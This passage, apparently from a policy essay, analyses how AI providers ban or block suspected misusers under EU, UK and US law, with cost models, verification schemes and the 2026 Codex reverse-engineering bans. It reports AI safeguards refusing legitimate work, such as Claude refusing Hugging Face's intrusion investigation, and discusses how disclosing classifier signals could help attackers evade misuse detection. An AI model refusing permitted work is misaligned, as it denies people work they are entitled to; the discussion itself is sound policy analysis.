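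This is close to the process that US courts required for the No Fly List, and Facebook owed it as a matter of contract. But the German judges weighed users' freedom of expression against Facebook's freedom to run its business. Private conversations with a chatbot matter less to public debate, so an AI provider could argue that it owes its users a simpler procedure.

OpenAI tells UK residents that they may be able to claim for breach of contract if it breaks its own terms when acting against their account. It aims to review their complaints and appeals within 10 business days, though complex cases may take longer.

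American users have a harder time in court. Courts have rejected many claims over social media bans under Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from many lawsuits over their handling of other people's content. It is less clear whether they would reject a claim over an AI ban on the same grounds, because the user would be suing over the loss of a product the company makes itself.

### The Rite Aid order

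The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against American companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The rule against deception is easier to apply to account bans. If a provider promised to review every appeal but never read them, it would be misleading its customers whether or not the bans were correct. But the FTC chooses its own cases, and individuals can't sue under this law.

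The commission's 2023 case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, concerned a private watchlist. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. Its database held tens of thousands of these people, often with poor photographs. When the software reported a match, employees might follow or search the customer, tell her to leave, or call the police. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, all supposedly for the same person. Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

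The FTC argued that this was unfair because Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. For example, it had not tested the system's accuracy or tracked its false positives, and it had discouraged employees from telling customers about the technology. The settlement order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. If it used any automated biometric security system, it had to notify people when it added them to the database and when it acted against them because of a match. It also had to investigate complaints and answer them in writing. It could omit an individual notice if safety concerns or the nature of the incident prevented one.

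The order therefore required Rite Aid to tell people both that they were on the list and what happened as a result. Most people on the US terrorist watchlist never receive such notice. But the order is a weak precedent because it bound only Rite Aid, which agreed to it without a court deciding that the law demanded these procedures. A public search by shop staff is also a more obvious injury than a closed chatbot account. Rite Aid shut its last stores in 2025, so there was little time to find out whether the complaint procedure worked.

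### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* regulates intermediary services, which transmit or store information their users provide. Its duties depend on the type of service. A hosting service stores information at a user's request. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes that information available to the public, unless doing so is a minor feature that can't work without the main service.

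Article 17 requires hosting services to give a statement of reasons when they restrict someone because her content is illegal or breaks their terms. It covers suspending or ending all or part of the service, as well as closing an account. In the final text published by the Council of the European Union, the statement must set out:

- what the provider has done and, where relevant, for how long;
- the facts and circumstances it relied on;
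- whether it used automated means to find the content or make the decision;
- the law or contract term concerned, and why the content breaks it;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

The user must receive this by the time the restriction starts. By contrast, OpenAI tells users on its moderation page only that it "may notify" them with details and reasons.

Article 17 has no exception for secret detection methods or for crime prevention. A provider that wants to protect its classifier has to rely on the requirement that reasons be as specific as "reasonably possible under the given circumstances". It must disclose that software flagged the user, but the article's list of required information doesn't mention scores, thresholds or the signals the software looks for. The statement must still allow the user to exercise the right to challenge the decision effectively, so "You broke our cybersecurity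 policy" would probably not be enough.

Under Article 17, a provider needn't give reasons if it has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive high-volume commercial content. The second exception wouldn't cover someone suspected of developing a weapon, but it would let a provider withhold its reasons from a small business that a classifier has mistaken for a spammer. Article 17 also doesn't apply to official orders to act against illegal content. In those cases, Article 9 separately requires the provider to tell the user about the order and the reasons for it, subject to national rules on criminal procedure.

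Article 18 requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Unlike the secrecy rules for banks, the article itself doesn't forbid them to tell the user.

Under Article 20, online platforms must also let users complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after learning of a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the answers, and the platform may not rely on software alone. If the complaint shows that the user's conduct didn't justify the restriction, the platform must reverse it without undue delay.

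Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases. Users pay little or nothing, and a platform that loses pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. But the decision doesn't bind either side, and the platform may decline to take part if someone has already resolved a dispute over the same content on the same grounds. Both articles exempt firms with fewer than 50 staff and modest revenue, unless they run a very large platform.

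### Chatbots, APIs and shared conversations

The drafters of the Act did not have chatbots in mind, and lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is a hosting service. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is one because it stores users' prompts. People expect to return to old conversations, so on this view sending a prompt is also an implicit request to store it. Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that large generative models fall outside the definition because the model, not the user, produces the text.

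Lorente and Gardhouse have the better argument about bans for misuse, because the provider usually acts on material the user provided by typing or uploading it. Their argument is weaker for a blocked answer, which OpenAI could describe as a decision about its own model's output.

The case for platform duties is stronger when users can share content publicly. Paying ChatGPT users can build custom versions called GPTs and list them in a public catalogue. Lorente and Gardhouse consider this enough to make that part of ChatGPT an online platform. They think shared conversations don't currently qualify, because people need a link to open them and can't browse or search for them. This distinction is a little weak, since a link on a popular website can reach far more people than an obscure GPT.

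An API that receives a request, returns an answer and keeps nothing for the customer probably isn't a hosting service. It may not even be an intermediary service, in which case the Act doesn't apply. If the customer also stores files with the provider, that storage looks like ordinary hosting. The table gives the most likely result for each feature, but courts haven't settled most of these questions.

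| Feature | Likely category | Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Complaints and outside settlement (Articles 20 and 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private chats | Hosting, though disputed | Probably | Probably not |
| Web search in a chatbot | Search engine | Unclear | No |
| API that only returns answers | Possibly outside the Act | Probably not | No |
| Files that a customer stores through an API | Hosting | Yes | No |
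| Conversation shared by link | Hosting | Yes | Probably not |
| Public catalogue of GPTs, or a public forum | Online platform | Yes | Yes |

One ban can affect several of these features. Suppose an engineer has published a GPT, and OpenAI closes her whole account over private prompts about software flaws. She could claim a right to complain, because Article 20 covers decisions to close an account and the closure also removes her GPT from the catalogue. OpenAI could answer that the prompts never reached the platform part of its service.

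The companies' own reports don't resolve this. For 2025, OpenAI reported on ChatGPT itself, search, GPTs, its developer forum and its video generator Sora, but not on its API. It told users they could challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 but didn't list them. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* limits its reporting under the Act to "certain features" of Claude.ai. The overview Anthropic published in February 2026 mentions blocking web addresses through an outside search company, so search is presumably one of these features. The overview doesn't list the others, so a banned Claude user can't tell from it whether Anthropic thinks it owes her a statement of reasons.

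### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold for this category is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function averaged about 185.6 million in the six months to September 30, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

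Under the designation, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including risks to fundamental rights, by January 2027. It will also face independent audits. These duties might lead it to examine wrongful bans as a general problem, but they don't entitle individual users to an explanation or an appeal. The Act requires explanations only from hosting services (Article 17) and appeals only from platforms (Articles 20 and 21). Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are a kind of hosting service, so Article 17 would apply to them, but this isn't explicit in the Act.

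In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the designation decision doesn't appear to separate search from ChatGPT's other functions. They think it remains open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. OpenAI may still have to include chat in its risk assessment as a "related system".

Some weaker duties apply to every intermediary service, including search engines. Providers must enforce their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard for users' fundamental rights (Article 14). They must also offer users a means of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools (Article 12). OpenAI's designated contact point for EU users is an AI chat interface, though it also gives an American toll-free telephone number.

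Someone who thinks a provider has broken the Act can complain to the regulator in her own country. She can also seek compensation for the damage.

### Automated bans under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not a service counts as a host or a platform. It protects only individuals, so a company like Belo couldn't use it to contest losing its organisation's account.

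Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must offer human intervention and let the person give their side and contest the decision. A provider may therefore be able to ban users automatically, as long as a human reconsiders the ban when a user objects.

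Many bans by AI providers probably involve no human decision. Anthropic doesn't publish the share, but it issued 11.4 million bans in half a year. Reviewing each for five minutes would have taken 950,000 hours, or about 950 people working full time. OpenAI said in its report for 2024 that staff had typically reviewed individual violations, while software counted each account's violations, sent warnings and could close the account. Whether Article 22 covers that system depends on how much the staff reviews influenced the decision to close an account.

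The effect of a ban also has to be significant. Losing a chatbot used for recipes almost certainly doesn't qualify, especially when it is easy to switch to a rival. A freelancer who loses her tools and two years of project history has a much better claim, and so does someone whose ban also locks them out of their Google account.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. SCHUFA, the German company that produced the scores, had argued that only the banks made decisions. A classifier's score could count in the same way if reviewers almost always follow it. That would make it harder for a provider to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm".

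### Explanations and trade secrets

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their data and, for automated decisions under Article 22, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough. The court suggested it might help to tell her how the outcome would have changed if her data had been different.

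If the provider told the engineer that her request would have passed with proof of authorisation from the program's owner, she would know what to send. But an attacker who learned which details would have changed his result could use them to rewrite his next prompt.

The credit company had said that its method was a trade secret, but the court didn't let it decide that for itself. A company that wants to withhold protected information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. As in *Khalid*, someone independent sees the material withheld from the affected person. A national law can't automatically deny access whenever a company invokes a trade secret.

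Governments may restrict these rights to protect national or public security, or to prevent and investigate crime. The restriction has to come from legislation, so a provider can't create one by writing "security reasons" in its terms.

### The Dutch rulings on Uber and X

Uber closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. It argued that its risk team had reviewed the cases, and a Dutch lower court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It held that these were automated decisions, because Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic, and that the drivers were therefore entitled to an explanation. The court also found that Uber's interest in trade secrets could not justify withholding an explanation from drivers who had lost their work.

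The case of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher who paid for an X account, is even closer to a false positive from a misuse classifier. In October 2023 he posted about an EU proposal to combat child sexual abuse material. X's automated systems apparently misclassified the post as connected with such material, and X hid his account from other users' searches without telling him.

In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in two judgments for a user whose account X had restricted. In one, it held that X had not given the reasons required by Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act or offered the proper contact point required by Article 12, and that X could not rely on a clause letting it restrict a paid service whenever it liked. In the other, it treated the restriction as an automated decision that significantly affected him, partly because he used the account professionally. It ordered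 X to explain the decision and held that X could not refuse by making a general appeal to trade secrets.

These rulings give good support to someone who earns a living through an account, but much less to a casual chatbot user. X's case also concerned a public platform, while most use of Claude or ChatGPT is private.

### British and proposed EU changes

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that allow most significant automated decisions but set tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data, such as health or religion. The main provisions took effect in February 2026. A company must still tell people about such decisions, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement",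 so a token human review wouldn't remove these safeguards.

UK law is also clearer about tipping off. A company can refuse someone access to their personal data to the extent that disclosure would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. It has to show this in the particular case, so the exception wouldn't justify a blanket refusal.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU technology law. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would help a provider defend automatic bans, though people could still ask for human review. Companies could also more easily refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. The proposal is not binding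 unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

### Lawsuits over AI accounts

No court seems to have published a judgment yet on whether an AI provider wrongly banned a user. Legion sued the government, and the plaintiff in the best-known 2026 case against a provider wanted an account to stay closed.

A woman sued OpenAI in California in April, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions. She also alleged that OpenAI's safety systems had deactivated his account and that employees had restored it. OpenAI said it suspended the account on April 8, the day before she sued. A judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

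The order was temporary and didn't decide whether her allegations were true, but it shows that a provider can be sued for restoring an account as well as for closing one. For now, restoring an account may look riskier to an American company, since a banned user can usually claim little beyond the fees they paid, while someone harmed by a restored user may claim for serious injury.

### Duties and exceptions

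| Duty | Who it binds | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid unfair or deceptive practices (FTC) | Most US companies | For unfairness, harm that consumers could avoid or that benefits outweigh |
| Notify people on a biometric watchlist and answer their complaints (Rite Aid order) | Rite Aid only | Notice prevented by safety concerns or the nature of the incident |
| Try to warn users before closing an account (OpenAI's European terms) | OpenAI, towards individual users in Europe | Warning not appropriate, likely damage from continued access, or a legal ban on warning |
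| Give reasonable notice before ending an open-ended consumer contract (EU consumer law) | Companies selling to consumers | Serious grounds |
| Give a statement of reasons (Digital Services Act, Article 17) | Hosting services | No contact details, deceptive high-volume commercial content, or an official order |
| Handle complaints with human supervision (Article 20) | Online platforms | Small firms |
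| Take part in outside dispute settlement (Article 21) | Online platforms | Small firms, or a dispute already resolved |
| Give access to data and explain automated decisions (GDPR, Article 15) | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | Trade secrets and other people's rights, after weighing; national laws on security or crime |
| Refrain from solely automated decisions with significant effects (GDPR, Article 22) | The same organisations | Contract, explicit consent or an authorising law, with safeguards; national laws on security or crime |
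| Give access to personal data (UK) | The same organisations in the UK | Likely prejudice to preventing or detecting crime; national security |
| Provide information, a chance to respond and human intervention for automated decisions (UK) | The same organisations in the UK | National security |

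## Choosing a restriction and verifying legitimate specialists

The Digital Services Act requires providers to enforce their terms proportionately. When a provider isn't sure that a user did anything wrong, it has to judge what is proportionate by how likely misuse is, how much harm the misuse would do, and how much a mistaken restriction would harm an innocent person.

### When to block and when to ban

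Suppose a provider has flagged an account and can do nothing, temporarily block risky requests, or ban the user. A wrongful ban costs 1, and leaving a real misuser alone costs 9. A temporary block costs an innocent user 0.1 and prevents 80% of a misuser's harm, so 1.8 of the 9 remains. A ban prevents all of it. If p is the probability that the user is a misuser, the expected costs are:

| Action | Expected cost | If p is 1% | If p is 10% | If p is 50% |
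|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9p | 0.09 | 0.90 | 4.50 |
| Block | 0.1(1 − p) + 1.8p | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Ban | 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Doing nothing and blocking have the same expected loss when p is 0.1 ÷ 7.3, or about 1.4%. Blocking and banning have the same expected loss when p is 0.9 ÷ 2.7, or 33%. Doing nothing therefore has the lowest expected loss when p is below 1.4%, blocking when it is between 1.4% and 33%, and banning when it is above 33%.

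If the provider could not block requests temporarily, it would ban everyone above 10%. The block spares innocent users between 10% and 33% from a ban and lets the provider act on suspicions between 1.4% and 10% that it would otherwise ignore. The invented classifier described earlier, with a precision of about 8%, would justify a block, but it would justify a ban only after the second check had raised precision to 81%.

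A classifier's score isn't a probability, so the provider would have to audit a sample of accounts with similar scores to find out how many were really misusing the service. It would also have to estimate the costs, and these vary a great deal between types of misuse:

| Type of misuse | Cost of a missed misuser | Block above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | 9 | 1.4% | 33% |
| Spam | 0.5 | 20% | 90% |
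| Biological weapons | 9,000 | 0.0014% | 0.05% |
| Biological weapons, if a block prevents 99.9% of the harm | 9,000 | 0.0011% | 9% |

With the first set of figures for biological weapons, the provider would ban nearly 2,000 innocent people, including many biologists, for each real misuser at the threshold. But the 9,000 figure is a guess, and it must average in would-be attackers who would have failed anyway. If the true figure were a tenth as large, the ban threshold would be about ten times higher.

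The last row suggests that reliably blocking dangerous answers is a better way to protect biologists. A ban then adds little, so the provider can wait until it is much more confident before imposing one.

The calculation also overstates the benefit of bans by assuming that they prevent all of the harm from misuse. If some banned misusers return with new accounts and a ban prevents only 90% of that harm, the threshold in the original case rises from 33% to 50%. If a ban prevents only 80%, it prevents no more than a block does, so the extra harm to people wrongly flagged is never justified.

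Mistakes harm some users more than others. If the harm from a wrongful ban is 10 for a freelancer instead of 1, the provider should be about 85% sure of misuse before banning her. A block can also do serious harm. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried to use Claude to investigate an intrusion into its systems, but the safeguards treated the attack logs as an attack and refused many requests, according to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Hugging Face used an open model on its own machines instead. If the harm from a block is 1 for a user like this instead of 0.1, the provider should take no action until the probability of misuse passes about 12%.

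### Acting first or asking first

A provider that gives a user two days to answer a warning risks only the harm the user could do in that time. Two more days of spam is tolerable, but someone seeking instructions for a dangerous pathogen might get them in a single reply.

The provider may therefore act before hearing the person if waiting could allow serious, irreversible harm, or if a warning would give an attacker time to finish the attack, but it should then hear the person quickly. In other cases it should warn or ask first, which is close to the rule that Germany's Federal Court of Justice imposed on Facebook.

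A warning is most useful when an innocent user can easily change what she is doing, such as sharing a login or running a script that sends thousands of requests. Asking is better when the provider needs a fact that only the user knows. The engineer testing a compiled program could say that her employer had approved the work and send a letter confirming it. An attacker could forge such a letter, so it wouldn't prove her claim, but it might lower the probability of misuse enough to lift a block.

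The provider can also block the request and ask for proof of authorisation at the same time, as long as the user can see that the request was blocked. If she doesn't answer, the provider shouldn't treat her silence as an admission of misuse, because she may be on holiday or have given up and switched to a competitor.

### Interim measures that preserve data and work

A temporary block does little harm to an innocent user only if it is short and narrow. If each week of the block does a tenth as much harm as a wrongful ban, ten weeks do as much harm as the ban. The block should therefore expire on a set date unless a reviewer renews it.

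While the case is open, the provider can restrict the type of request it is worried about and leave the rest of the account alone. If it has to suspend the whole account, it can still let the user read and export her conversations and files, stop charging her for the subscription, and hold any prepaid credit. If some of the files contain attack code, the provider can hold those back and release the rest. It should not delete anything until the appeal deadline has passed, since lost data may be impossible to restore.

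Bans on whole organisations are much harder to justify. Suppose a provider is certain that one of a firm's 60 employees is an attacker but can't tell which. Banning everyone would wrongly ban 59 people, doing 59 units of harm to prevent 9. Temporarily blocking risky requests from all 60 would do 5.9 units of harm to the innocent employees and prevent 7.2, so it would be narrowly worthwhile. Meanwhile, the firm's administrator could help find the account responsible, but she would need to keep her own login to check usage records and cancel stolen access keys.

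The calculation changes if the firm itself is probably a front for attackers, because then few of the 60 people are innocent. But the provider needs more evidence than one employee's flagged conversation to conclude that about the firm.

### The ban over a Samsung television

In autumn 2026, hobbyists began using a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything to have AI agents take apart the software in devices they owned. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, reported that people had installed new operating systems on televisions and revived gadgets that manufacturers had abandoned. Some who used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then received warnings or lost their accounts.

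One was a security researcher who posts as log4j. On October 23, two days after publishing an analysis of his own 2025 Samsung television, he wrote that OpenAI had banned him for "cyber abuse", which cost him about $500 in credit. He said he had only reverse-engineered his own devices locally and had never used OpenAI's models to look for malicious vulnerabilities or build tools to exploit them.

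On October 26, OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni replied publicly to complaints about such restrictions. He called the restrictions "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", and said that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem.

On November 3, log4j posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologised and said it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access. OpenAI restored his access after 11 days. 凤凰网 noted that the email did not mention reverse engineering or any policy change.

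If the screenshot is genuine, OpenAI has acknowledged that the ban was a mistake. It is less certain that the television caused it. The timing makes that plausible, but OpenAI has not publicly said what its systems flagged. Like Fikre after he came off the No Fly List, log4j has little assurance, beyond an engineer's social media post, that he can carry on as before.

Other people have made similar complaints, and these remain allegations:

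- A Codex user said on October 12 that OpenAI had banned his four-year-old account after he tried Reverse Engineer Anything, as VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) reported.
- A developer whose team had been testing the security of its own app said that OpenAI banned his account in June and refused his appeal (*Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*).
- A recruiter for cybersecurity jobs blamed résumés he had pasted into ChatGPT, which contained phrases like "exploit development". According to tanwe, in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, OpenAI rejected his appeal with a form reply. A member of staff then moved the complaint to a private support ticket, so the outcome isn't public.

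OpenAI defines cyber abuse as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system, and includes dual-use work done with malicious intent or without proper authorisation. A classifier can detect that someone is extracting a television's software, but the same request could come from the owner or from someone looking for a way to hack other people's televisions. OpenAI could have blocked log4j's requests and asked him whose television it was.

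Gogineni's reply also suggests that a ban was the wrong choice. If the restrictions were "mostly accidental", fewer than half of these flags were correct. That share might still be above the 33% threshold, but it is below the 50% threshold that applies if a tenth of the harm continues after a ban.

Claude users reported refusals but not bans. Anthropic deliberately blocks much work on compiled programs, so many of these users were probably objecting to that policy, and better classifiers wouldn't help them.

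Matt Brown, a security researcher, said he was buying hardware to run open models himself because the large companies' rules change without warning. If many researchers do this, providers will no longer see any of their work. Attackers can run open models too, which is another reason to doubt that a ban prevents all of the harm.

### How verification changes the probability of misuse

Trusted access schemes let verified specialists use capabilities that are blocked for others. The provider asks about identity and authorisation before the work starts, so it doesn't have to guess them from a conversation.

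Suppose 5% of the people who ask a model to write working attack code are misusers. The provider should block everyone who asks under the original thresholds. It then offers verification, which 60% of the innocent people and 2% of the misusers pass. Only about 0.2% of the verified group are misusers, well below 1.4%, so the provider can let them work.

The verification scheme prevents wrongful flags only if the classifier takes into account whether a user is verified. Otherwise, a verified tester who asks for attack code all day will still be flagged, and a reviewer will have to clear the flags one at a time.

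### The OpenAI and Anthropic schemes

OpenAI's cybersecurity scheme, Daybreak Trusted Access, has two tiers. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access until October 2026 and now has three.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | For individuals, proof of identity, a paid plan and a physical security key | Defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and testing fixes |
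| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | A review of the organisation and its intended use | Authorised attack testing and vulnerability research |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business verification, a description of the work, and account security | Much the same as Daybreak Blue |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence such as accreditations or test reports, plus background checks and stricter security | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and developing attack tools |
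| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | An in-depth review in collaboration with the US government | Authorised attack testing of critical systems such as power grids |

Approval doesn't unlock every model. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, for example, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Daybreak Red. Organisations with Red can also use specialised models, though GPT-6 Cyber, the most recent, needs separate approval. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set. If this works reliably, it would reduce the harm a dishonest or careless member could do.

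Anthropic's programme covers its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The engineer who used Fable could probably qualify for Defense Access, but she would have to switch to one of those models.

Neither scheme helps biologists. Anthropic says its biology safeguards still apply in every tier, and Daybreak is only for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced a separate special access programme for vetted life-science researchers when it released GPT-5 in August 2025.

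Members of both cybersecurity schemes are still flagged. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email that its recipient published in September, said that dual-use work such as basic penetration testing would no longer be blocked by default. Ransomware development and mass data theft would stay blocked, and monitoring would continue. The email also warned that legitimate work would occasionally be blocked, and it offered a form for reporting these blocks and promised that staff would review each one reported. This review is a useful safeguard because the reviewer already knows who the user is and what work she described.

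OpenAI similarly warns that it may still block, slow or reroute requests from approved users, including requests that are too ambiguous. Members can contact its support staff if it blocks a clearly defensive request. A block can also happen simply because a member forgot to turn on Daybreak, which is off by default in Codex, and so got the standard safeguards. Neither company states on its programme page how often it wrongly flags members, so outsiders can't tell how much protection membership gives.

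### Who can't get verified

Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier at either company. An independent researcher who develops attack tools may be as skilled and honest as someone at a testing firm, but the firm can get access that she can't. This is partly justified, because an employer can supervise its staff and has contracts showing which systems they may test. It is still hard on people who find and report flaws in their spare time.

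Students have less evidence to show that they are legitimate specialists. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described a practitioner whom Anthropic blocked one morning and approved three hours after he applied. The newsletter guessed that the approval depended on public work tied to an organisation, such as published research or conference talks. Anthropic does not currently list a publication record among its requirements for Defense Access, so a student with identification and a convincing description of her work might qualify. But she would need a paid plan, and OpenAI would also require a physical security key. A 17-year-old can't join Daybreak.

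Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie, which excludes people whose ID has expired or who never had one. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. For organisations, according to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company also considers the local legal environment and the risk that someone could force an organisation to hand over its access, neither of which an honest firm can do anything about.

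Verification can also fail for people who have the right documents. Alenezi said he was a certified bug bounty hunter, someone companies pay to report flaws, and that OpenAI's checks of his documents kept failing (*Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*). Another applicant said that OpenAI refused him even though he had passed the identity check, and that support staff could not escalate the case (*"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*). He said Anthropic had verified him immediately. A third user reported losing access a day after OpenAI approved it (*Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*).

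These reports come from the users themselves, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to refuse some of them. But OpenAI has acknowledged that a technical error in its verification process led it to remove some individuals' access. It told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff can't override a refusal or give details of the checks behind it. Someone wrongly refused therefore has little way to contest the decision, and may later receive flags that membership would have prevented. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which helps if they can work out what to change.

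The schemes can make things worse for people outside them, who look more suspicious as more specialists pass verification. In the invented case, 5% of those asking for attack code were misusers. Once 60% of the innocent people have passed verification, about 11% of those who remain are misusers. If 90% passed, the figure would be 34%, just above the threshold for a ban.

That inference is unfair to people who could not have applied. If OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in someone's country, her lack of membership isn't evidence of her intentions, and her probability of misuse is still 5%. A provider that treats non-membership as evidence of misuse should at least not count it against people who were ineligible. It could also accept other evidence of legitimacy, such as a reference from a university or a bug bounty platform, and approve a single project for someone who can't get general access.

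Members give up some privacy. Anthropic normally requires them to let it retain their data, though some organisations are exempt, and by default it lets staff review automated flags. Staff can then discover that a flag was wrong, but they may also read about software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. A researcher who works under a pseudonym, as log4j does, would have to give the company their legal identity. Providers could reduce this loss of privacy by deleting document images once the check is complete and keeping only the result.

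## What a notice or an appeal reveals to an adversary

Verification won't cover everyone, so providers will go on flagging honest people, who will want to know why. A provider can refuse to tell them, arguing that any explanation would help attackers. US officials similarly fear that a suspect who learned he was on a watchlist might work out how they found him, change his behaviour or destroy evidence. These harms don't all come from the same piece of information.

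### Five separate disclosures

Suppose a provider bans two users on the same day for asking its model to find flaws in compiled programs. One is an engineer working with her employer's approval. The other is looking for a way into hospital networks. Both find out about the ban when they try to log in. The provider could also tell them:

- that it detected misuse;
- which rule they broke;
- which conduct it noticed;
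- which signal or threshold caught them;
- what else it is investigating.

Telling an attacker that he was banned for misuse gives him little, since his account is already closed. It does rule out a payment fault or a location check as the reason, which helps him slightly if he also paid with a stolen card. An engineer banned by mistake needs this information more, because without it she can't tell whether to send a billing record or a letter from her employer.

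An attacker usually learns little from a notice that names the rule he broke, because the provider has already published the rule and he knew he was breaking it. If he broke several rules and the notice names only one, he might conclude that the provider missed the others. But an engineer who was wrongly flagged can't argue that she kept to a rule unless she knows which one it is.

A wrongly banned user also needs to know which conversation caused the ban, or she can't explain that conversation. Naming it is a bigger risk, because an attacker who held 500 conversations and hears about one may conclude that the other 499 went unnoticed. But if the provider routinely names only enough conduct to justify a ban, the attacker can't safely conclude that. The provider can also name the most blatant example, which the attacker would have expected it to catch.

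Knowing the signal or threshold helps the attacker far more than the engineer, because he can use it on his next account and pass it on to others. The engineer doesn't need to know a request's score to explain why she sent it. But if she doesn't know the signal, she can't show that it is unreliable, for example because it reacts to a phrase that everyone in her profession uses. Someone who can examine the classifier in confidence could make that argument for her.

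An attacker who learns that the provider has linked his account to others, or reported him to the police, can warn his accomplices. The engineer doesn't need this information to contest the ban, though she may need it later if the provider has reported her.

A rough calculation helps to separate these cases. Let *p* be the share of flagged users who really are misusing the service, *B* the benefit of an explanation to an innocent user, and *G* the harm an attacker can do with it. If the information helps only the person who receives it, the provider should disclose it when:

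(1 − p) × B > p × G

At the 8% precision of the invented classifier described earlier, disclosure is worthwhile unless *G* is more than about 11 times *B*. At 81%, after the second check, disclosure is worthwhile only if *G* is less than about a quarter of *B*. Confirming a ban the user has already discovered would normally pass even the stricter test, because *G* is close to zero.

The calculation doesn't work for a detection signal, because one attacker who learns the signal can share it with the others. At 8% precision, a group of ten recipients has a 57% chance of including at least one misuser, and a group of a hundred almost certainly includes one. The provider should assume that anything it tells every banned user about its signals will reach attackers, even if most of those users are innocent.

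### The dispute over Recommendation 7

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board split over whether the government should confirm that someone is on the watchlist. In Recommendation 7 of the board's January 2025 watchlist report, the majority wanted the government to tell US citizens and permanent residents more when they complain about repeated airport searches, since these travelers can already infer that they are on the list. Board member Beth Williams dissented because she thought confirmation could help terrorists evade detection.

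How much a traveller can infer from being searched depends on what he already knew. Suppose officers search listed people on every flight and everyone else 5% of the time. Each search then makes the odds that a traveller is listed 20 times higher. The table compares an ordinary traveller, who starts with a 1 in 50,000 chance of being listed, with a man who has trained with a militant group and puts his own chance at 10%.

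| Searches in a row | Ordinary traveller | Man who trained with militants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.04% | 69% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 98% |
| 3 | 14% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 98% | Almost 100% |

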